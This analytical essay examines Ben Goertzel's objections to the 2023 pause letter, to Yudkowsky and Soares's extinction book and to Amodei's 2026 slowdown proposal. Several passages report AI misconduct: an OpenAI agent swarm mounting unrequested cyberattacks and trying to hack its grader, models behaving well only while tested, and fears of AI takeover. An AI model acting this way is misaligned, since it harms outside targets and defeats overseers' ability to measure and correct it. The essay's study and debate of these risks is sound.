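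He may be right, and success at the Olympiad does not show that an LLM alone can become AGI. But a formal verifier does not explain the Olympiad results, because the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, not the code that a verifier checks. In 2023 he had also made an exception for "radically different" architectures that OpenAI might build and sell under the GPT name. An LLM with a proof checker and a memory store hardly seems different enough to qualify. The exception does not support his case against the letter either, since the signatories asked for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, whatever developers attached to them. He had treated the three weaknesses as a reason not to worry about the next few models, but one of them, the trouble with long chains of reasoning, had become much less severe in little more than two years.

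### The burden of proof

Goertzel next argued that the signatories had not shown there was an emergency. He again relied on Max More's proactionary principle, and compared the strong justification it requires to that needed for limiting free speech. Americans accept a ban on shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, but not on speech that might indirectly lead to lawbreaking. Similarly, Goertzel would ban an LLM that demonstrably turned its users into murderous psychopaths, or a 3D printer made for printing bombs, but not general-purpose printers, even though some can print guns. He wrote that the letter's questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control were important, but "weak tea" as grounds for an emergency stop. In an AFP interview carried by The Star, he said that the internet also spreads misinformation, yet nobody has banned it.

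The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In a later interview with the news site Semafor, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, compared this to the rules for medicines, under which a biotech company has to wait if it needs longer to convince the experts (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

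Goertzel's version of the principle is stricter than More's. In the passage he quoted, More recommends measures proportionate to "the probability and magnitude of impacts". By that standard, a modest chance of an enormous disaster can justify a restriction, even if the danger is years away. Goertzel turned this into a rule against pausing technologies that pose "no immediate huge deadly threat". The word "immediate" matters because he expected any danger to arrive quickly. Later in the essay he wrote that an AGI as good as a smart human at computer science, mathematics and engineering would need at most a few years to become radically more intelligent. Waiting for a visible threat works well for 3D printers, which people can ban after the first few are used to make bombs, but less well for a machine that might be out of control before the threat is visible.

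Goertzel had a stronger case against the letter itself, which contained four rhetorical questions and few details about how a model slightly larger than GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also had not signed it and who found "a few too many gaps" in the story leading from training GPT-5 to the death of his children. Aaronson added that he could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 saved the world.

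### Rivals, jobs and what six months could do

Goertzel also argued that a pause would hurt whoever observed it. If American companies stopped, he said, China could "fairly easily" overtake them in LLMs, and it readily used AI for the military and espionage. He quoted the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who predicted that a moratorium would only hide the work from the public and leave the most powerful AIs with the most secretive and paranoid people.

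The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. Tegmark told Albergotti that lobbyists had overhyped the Chinese threat. He said the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, and that it had reason to stop them from building a superintelligence because one might overthrow it.

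Tegmark's point about motive is plausible for superintelligence, but less so for ordinary military uses of AI, which do not threaten the government that has them. If six months is too short for rivals to gain much, as the institute argued, it is probably too short for regulators to do much either, and the institute admitted that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A longer pause would give regulators more time, but also China, so it would depend much more on an international agreement. Raymond's prediction applies to a moratorium that people can evade, whereas the letter called for a verifiable one. In his interview Tegmark suggested that governments might begin to verify it by tracking the few companies that make the necessary chips and the huge computing centres that use them, which are visible from space.

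Goertzel argued that a six-month pause would not repair the economy. He told AFP that systems like ChatGPT could make perhaps 80 per cent of jobs obsolete, even without AGI. He considered this a benefit, because people can find better things to do than work for a living, but he worried about the transition, especially in developing countries that could not afford a basic income. He admitted that he did not know how to solve all the social problems. In the essay he argued that technology and society have to change together, so nobody can stop technology, rearrange society and then start technology again. He expected nothing important to change in six months, with companies still turning publicly funded inventions into profits for shareholders.

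The signatories had not promised that a six-month pause would do much about jobs. They asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic disruption, and the institute hoped the pause would give these some political momentum. It also suspected that the laboratories would welcome a break but kept going because their competitors did. Goertzel is probably right that six months would have changed little about jobs. But the same reasoning could support a longer pause, and he gave no reason to think that governments would prepare better while the technology moved faster.

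No laboratory paused, so nobody found out whether China would have caught up. By September, companies and customers had sped up their adoption of AI. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and had never expected an immediate pause. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a planned international summit in Britain as signs of success.

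### The cost of delay

Goertzel's highest-stakes argument was medical. He wrote that about 130,000 people die every day from age-related diseases, and that even a slightly superhuman AGI could put "a very major dent" in the problem. He also cited the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said there may be a 10 per cent chance that people will die if somebody builds AGI, but a 100 per cent chance if nobody does.

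Goertzel did not apply his figure of 130,000 deaths a day to the letter's proposal, but over six months it adds up to about 24 million deaths, or 0.3 per cent of the eight billion people now alive. Suppose that a six-month pause delays AGI by six months, and that AGI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. The pause would then save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. On Bach's figure of 10 per cent, that means reducing the risk by only about 3 per cent. If AGI prevented half of the deaths, or took years of clinical trials to prevent any, the required reduction would be even smaller. Bach's comparison also concerns never building AGI, which the signatories did not propose.

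So even a slight reduction in a serious risk of extinction would far outweigh 24 million deaths. But it is hard to know whether a six-month pause would reduce the risk at all. If it only delayed the same danger, those deaths would be a terrible loss, and the pause would save no one.

The medical argument also fits poorly with Goertzel's view of LLMs. He wrote that pausing them "won't necessarily slow down the path to AGI". He added that a pause might even speed AGI up if the engineers moved to better approaches, though he thought their employers would more likely put them on short-term products. If a pause does not delay AGI, it does not delay AGI's cures, and the 24 million deaths can't be attributed to it. The only loss would be whatever good a better chatbot would have done in those six months. Goertzel's example of such good was a news story about ChatGPT correctly diagnosing a dog after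 a vet had failed to.

Goertzel could hold both views because he thought LLMs were a useful part of AGI but not enough for it. His project, OpenCog Hyperon, combined them with logical reasoning and evolving programs, and he wrote that a pause would slow progress towards such systems. But then a pause would delay the dangers of AGI as well as the benefits, so he could no longer call it irrelevant. He could still have argued that the benefits outweighed the dangers, but that would have required some estimate of the risk, and he gave none.

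The letter may even have suited his plans. He wanted decentralised projects to "move faster than Big Tech", and the signatories were asking big tech to pause. The institute had said the pause concerned a very small number of developers, and the pause would not have restricted research on other kinds of AGI. If LLMs really were not the main route to AGI, Hyperon would have gained six months on its richest competitors.

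### The extinction statement

On 30 May a one-sentence statement appeared: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gave critics much less to dispute than the March letter, which had hundreds of words of demands. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the notable signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had refused to sign the March letter, according to Mindplex, so signing the new statement did not commit anyone to a pause. The list of notable signatories does not include Goertzel or anyone from Meta's leadership.

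Goertzel does not seem to have replied to the statement directly, though he may have mentioned it in one of his many online posts. His other remarks that year suggest that he accepted much of it. In April he had called for "a bit of caution and care" and written that AGI's good intentions would be crucial once it could make creative leaps. In July he told SuperDataScience that nobody could rationally put the risk from superhuman AGI at zero, but that there was no rational reason to assume it was very high. The signatories had not said that the risk was high, and a risk can deserve priority because of what is at stake, as readers on LessWrong had told him in 2010.

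Goertzel would probably have objected to treating AI only as a danger. In the April essay he pointed out that AGI might also prevent extinction, with vaccines against bioweapons or defences against meteors, and he considered such outcomes at least as likely as those in which it kills everyone. These possible benefits are a reason to want AGI, but they don't make the risk less worth reducing.

Goertzel told the London Futurists Podcast that a superintelligence's most likely attitude towards people would be indifference, according to Chace in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*. Yudkowsky feared that indifference, and Goertzel's essay quoted him saying that an AI that neither loves nor hates people can still use their atoms. Goertzel answered that builders do not relocate the ants on a plot of land, but people do try to keep insect species from dying out and set aside wilderness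 for animals. Some people do, but people have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, so the comparison is rather weak reassurance. In the essay he put more trust in upbringing, and expected early AGIs to learn compassion by working with people in medicine, education and the arts.

The July interview is also where Goertzel came closest to arguing for slowing down. He expected human-level AGI in three to seven years, and thought automation would cause so much disruption before then that the best remedy was to develop a benevolent AGI quickly. But he also thought the best way to make sure it was benevolent was "not to rush it" and to take time over its motives and ethics. He called this trade-off "very bad" and did not resolve it. The pause letter's signatories made much the same point about time, but he doubted governments could use extra time well, since they had failed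 to regulate far simpler things. He preferred to give the world open and democratic tools and let it work out how to use them.

### Reception

The press treated Goertzel more as a colourful character than as the leader of an opposition. AFP described his leopard-print cowboy hat and said he was in "provocateur mode", and the headline in The Star was about jobs, not the pause. The few comments under the Mindplex essay were friendly. Goertzel had quoted one commenter's 2015 warning about a "highway to tyranny" against Bostrom, and this reader now accused the letter's signatories of the same elitism. He cited their line that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", although on its face that line takes power away from an elite.

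Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast of human-level AI by 2029 Goertzel shared, also declined to sign. He thought that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind those who did not, and that the world would lose benefits in medicine and other fields. He also found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague. The Future of Life Institute's answer to this last objection was to set a limit on the computation used in training.

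Other critics rejected the terms of the whole argument, complaining that the institute put imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate concerns, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The first paper in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had co-written about the harms of ever larger language models. The institute replied that it also cared about present harms such as discrimination, and that nobody had to choose between the two concerns.

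Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), arguing that the race to build AGI grew out of overlapping ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. One of these is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Gebru and Torres argued that the people who promise utopia from AGI and the people who fear extinction from it belong to the same movement.

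Goertzel's own history supports the last part. He chairs Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, and he told Shapira that he and Yudkowsky were both on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, in the late 1990s. He credited the group's name to Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to a minority on the list who thought it obvious that machines could far surpass human intelligence. Max More also wrote the principle that Goertzel used against the pause. This history does not settle whether AGI would be dangerous, since a belief can be true regardless of where it came from. But Gebru and Torres also objected that nobody can properly test a system as loosely defined as AGI for safety, and that objection applies to Goertzel's plans as much as to OpenAI's. Goertzel told SuperDataScience that the lack of a fixed definition was "a feature", and that biologists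 manage without a fixed definition of life.

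## Replies to a book on extinction and to calls for a slowdown, 2024–2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, and they want governments to stop such attempts worldwide. Goertzel replied within about two weeks in his personal newsletter. He granted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but he called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". He said the core of his answer was the same as in 2010, but the subject had become more urgent because he expected human-level AGI around 2029.

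### Random minds and trained minds

Goertzel now accepted that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, but he thought this irrelevant because nobody will choose one that way. He argued that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. John Clark, who had been on the same mailing list as Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, wrote in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025) that he especially liked this passage.

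The book's argument does not depend on random choice, though. Developers do not write an LLM's behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts a huge set of numbers until the output scores well, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it. Many different inner drives could produce the same good score in training. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, which left them with a taste for sweetness that people now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. They expect training to leave an AI with similarly unintended drives, which a superintelligence could pursue in ways that harm everyone.

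A trained mind can be very different from what its makers wanted even if it is far from random. The comparison with evolution does not settle whether this will happen, because developers, unlike evolution, have an aim and can test a model, look inside it and train it again. Goertzel needed to show that they can do this well enough to get the mind they want.

He also wrote that the authors treated beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in the comments that their claim covers only superintelligence built with something like today's technology. The reader largely agreed with them, and thought neural networks could never be made safe enough, but was working on a different approach. Goertzel could have argued that the claim doesn't cover his own approach, since he too thinks the big companies are building the wrong kind of system. He describes Hyperon as a design for self-understanding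 and moral agency. But the claim may still partly apply to Hyperon, because he plans to include an LLM in it and because the claim also depends on how well people understand what they are building.

Goertzel considered the book harmful as well as wrong. He thought that telling people AGI development is doomed would drive it underground or into the hands of an elite, and leave it to those who don't care about safety. He called a halt "next to impossible by this point". If he is right, a campaign for one may mainly discourage careful people. But fear can also make developers more careful, and he gave no evidence that the harms he predicted would outweigh this benefit.

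### Whether LLMs have learned values

Goertzel's more ambitious claim was that intelligence and values develop together. He pointed out that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles or earthworms, and that humans can empathise with a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion even if intelligence played no part. Octopuses are also intelligent, but they are not usually considered especially compassionate.

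Goertzel wrote that LLMs already show a link between intelligence and values, and that developers' success in influencing the models' behaviour hints that AIs can learn values. The second point counts against the first. If developers can train equally capable models to behave well or badly, a model's ability puts little limit on its values, which is roughly the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel's case for optimism needs only the second point, so it depends mainly on how reliably the training works.

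Developers have had some success in using training to change how models behave. In his post about Goertzel's reply, Clark noted that Anthropic's newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. It is harder to tell whether training has changed what a model values, because models sometimes recognise tests and may behave well only until the test ends.

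Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a more worrying case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The attempt to hack the grading system suggests that the agents were pursuing a good score more than the work it was meant to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce this kind of by-product. But the incident does not show how often training fails in this way, or whether better training could prevent it.

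### The debate with Shapira

Goertzel defended his position at length in his 2026 debate with Liron Shapira. They must have recorded it between April and August, because Goertzel mentioned Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, and spoke of the end of the summer as still to come. They agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Goertzel added that a less intelligent AI could too, if somebody connected buggy code to the American military's weapons. He also expected human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months.

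Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, and Goertzel jokingly answered "π percent", because pi is "a very nice number". He said that nobody had a rational way to estimate the odds. He did think that 0.0001 per cent felt too low for catastrophe from any cause, given nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them, and he expected worse weapons even without AGI. Shapira replied that the size of this other risk matters. If civilisation had an 80 per cent chance of destroying itself anyway, a dangerous AGI might be worth a desperate gamble, but at 10 per cent it would make more sense to be careful. Goertzel said that an estimate would not change what he did. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can save humanity from itself, since he must already be comparing the two risks to believe that, even if he cannot put numbers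 on them.

Shapira then asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would speed things up: "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." The dial would halve his lead without changing the order in which the groups finished. If his group needed three years and its closest rival four, his lead would fall from a year to six months. Governments would also have half as long to prepare, since the dial speeds up only research.

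His answer depends on his group being ahead, and he gave Shapira little reason to think so. After three years of work, Hyperon's infrastructure "now basically works", but his team was still rebuilding two decades of prototypes on top of it, and he said the project needed a lot more computing power and people. Around 2007 he had given talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and he told Shapira that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT. The companies trying hardest now are his competitors. If one of them is ahead, speeding up AI development brings forward the outcome he fears, in which people who care mainly about money or power build the first AGI.

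Under Shapira's questioning, Goertzel also said that a mind combining great intelligence with terrible goals is probably possible, though he was unsure whether such minds are common. He still called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", because he thought what matters is whether people are likely to build one. He thought they could avoid it by designing an AGI with compassion among its top goals and then raising it through useful work with people. He said that bringing up his three adult children to be kind was "not that hard". Shapira objected that it is difficult to know how much of their kindness was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said that an AGI's designers would have to supply that capacity. The comparison with parenting therefore leaves out the hard part, because parents don't have to design a child's capacity for compassion. Goertzel considered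 designing it a major engineering job, comparable to building a laptop or a bridge, and expected more trouble from politics and fundraising.

### Keeping good goals

In 2015 Goertzel had tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. By 2026 he had a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable AGI would keep them. He based it on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a process leaves something unchanged. In his argument, the process is an AI rewriting itself, and its compassion stays unchanged. Goertzel explained that before altering its own code, a very capable system could simulate how the altered version would affect the world and reject any change that would damage its goals.

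Goertzel still believed that minds outgrow what they were, and he told Shapira that permanently fixing the values of 2026 in a powerful system would risk bizarre failures. The two views are compatible if a general concern for sentient beings survives while more specific goals change.

The argument offers no reassurance about a system that starts out nasty. Goertzel had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate anyway, but had not "quite managed to yet". The simulation idea even suggests the opposite, since a selfish machine could use it to reject any change that would make it kinder. So the outcome depends heavily on the goals an AI has when it first becomes able to protect them.

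Goertzel had no such argument for an AGI that is only about as intelligent as a person, because it could not predict the effects of changes to itself well enough. He thought the main obstacle to a proof was the lack of a workable formal model of the human world, and he complained that the money was going to copies of ChatGPT and killer robots instead. He feared the stage of human-level AGI most, because people would be trying to use early AGIs for their own ends. He imagined Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling one and forcing it to improve itself faster than the others. He preferred that many groups around the world have their own AGIs. That might prevent a dictatorship, but it would also mean more early AGIs whose goals nobody can guarantee.

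Goertzel was already seeing small failures of this kind in OmegaClaw, his team's experimental AI agent. It combines an LLM with a symbolic memory of what it has done and why, and it can rewrite its own code during a conversation. Sometimes it misunderstood a request and did "the wrong dumb thing", and occasionally it changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team now has it test each change on a copy of itself first. That should catch changes that break the agent, but a change that leaves it working well with slightly different goals would be much harder to notice. Goertzel said the agents were not intelligent enough to be dangerous in themselves, and that his team had not yet added the motivational system meant to make them compassionate. The failures therefore do not test that system, but they do support his view that researchers learn things from experiments that they would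 not learn from theory.

### Amodei's call and Goertzel's answer

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei made a much more moderate proposal than the book's. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had quit and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not ask them to stop training. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down.

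Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

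This resembles Goertzel's own 2010 recommendation to build early systems, study them and then decide how to proceed. The swarm also fits awkwardly with his argument to Shapira that superintelligences would probably work together because agents that share ideas solve more problems than agents that compete. OpenAI's agents did work with each other, but they also attacked people. However, they all came from one company, so they are not a fair test of the diverse network he wants.

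Two days later Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, wrote mainly about Amodei's motives. He granted that much of what the worried researchers said was reasonable, including that "we're proceeding without adequate care", but he thought their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. To explain this, he first cited the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued that natural selection works on both individuals and groups. Individual selection favours people who look after themselves, group selection favours people who make sacrifices for their tribe, and everyone inherits both tendencies. Goertzel then drew on Freud to argue that people in a large society learn to hide some of their motives, even from themselves. What is good for one person is usually good for the rest in a small band, but the two often conflict in a society of millions,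 so people come to believe a flattering story about why they act as they do.

Goertzel's point does not depend on the importance Wilson gave to group selection, which many evolutionary biologists dispute. It requires only that people have mixed motives and are bad at seeing them, which is hardly controversial. But this applies to everybody, as Goertzel himself said, and he admitted that he had given in to grandiosity and self-protection more than once. The theory gives readers a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it is not evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development or whether a slower pace would make it safer.

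The title implies that Amodei meant the slowdown to fail. Some of his proposal suits Anthropic, since he wanted coordination that would preserve the companies' commercial advantage and the United States' lead. But he also committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators even if its rivals did not. The evaluators would have access much like employees', check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. This commitment makes it less likely that the whole plan was for show, although letting evaluators in is much easier than slowing down.

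Goertzel's remarks to Shapira suggest that he might accept a slowdown under conditions he does not expect to see. He called the idea of a benevolent, democratic world government choosing the pace of AGI "a pleasant idea to science fictionally speculate about". He also thought that an AGI should improve itself more slowly than it could, but feared that an arms race would prevent this. So he wants restraint at the most dangerous stage, but would leave that restraint to a well-designed AGI and its developers. If somebody else builds the first AGI, only an agreement like the one Amodei proposed would provide it.

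The essay seems to have drawn little response beyond Goertzel's own readers, but others shared its suspicions. On LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, pointed out that the companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and then sped up, and had released stronger models within weeks of endorsing a slower pace. Amodei's proposal allows progress to continue, so new releases do not break it, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether anybody has slowed down. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed that a citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, should set the pace, which would answer the charge of elitism without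 ruling out a slowdown.

### SingularityNET's stake

Goertzel also has a financial interest in this dispute. In 2024 SingularityNET combined its cryptocurrency token with those of two other blockchain projects to form the ASI Alliance, named after artificial superintelligence. Goertzel joked that building a token called ASI was easier than building superintelligence, because "hype goes faster than technology". On the day of the debate, Shapira put the market value of the alliance's token at $541 million. That is the price of one token multiplied by the number in circulation, and most of it does not belong to SingularityNET. SingularityNET did keep a reserve of tokens when it first sold them to the public, though, and it pays developers from that reserve, so it can fund more work when the price rises.

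Goertzel was also raising money for OpenBGI ("open beneficial general intelligence"), a new venture with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm. He expected it to become the biggest user of SingularityNET's network. In his example, a professional might pay $500 a month for an AI assistant, and the system would convert the payment into ASI tokens behind the scenes, increasing demand for them. A strict halt to AGI research would threaten this plan, but a slowdown that applied only to the largest companies might help it.

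None of this makes his arguments wrong. Amodei also runs a company with a great deal at stake, and anyone can judge the point about random minds without knowing who owns tokens. Claims that outsiders must largely take on Goertzel's word need more scrutiny, above all his claim that his group is likely to reach AGI first. He would speed up everyone's research because he believes this, and it is also the belief he would most like investors to share.
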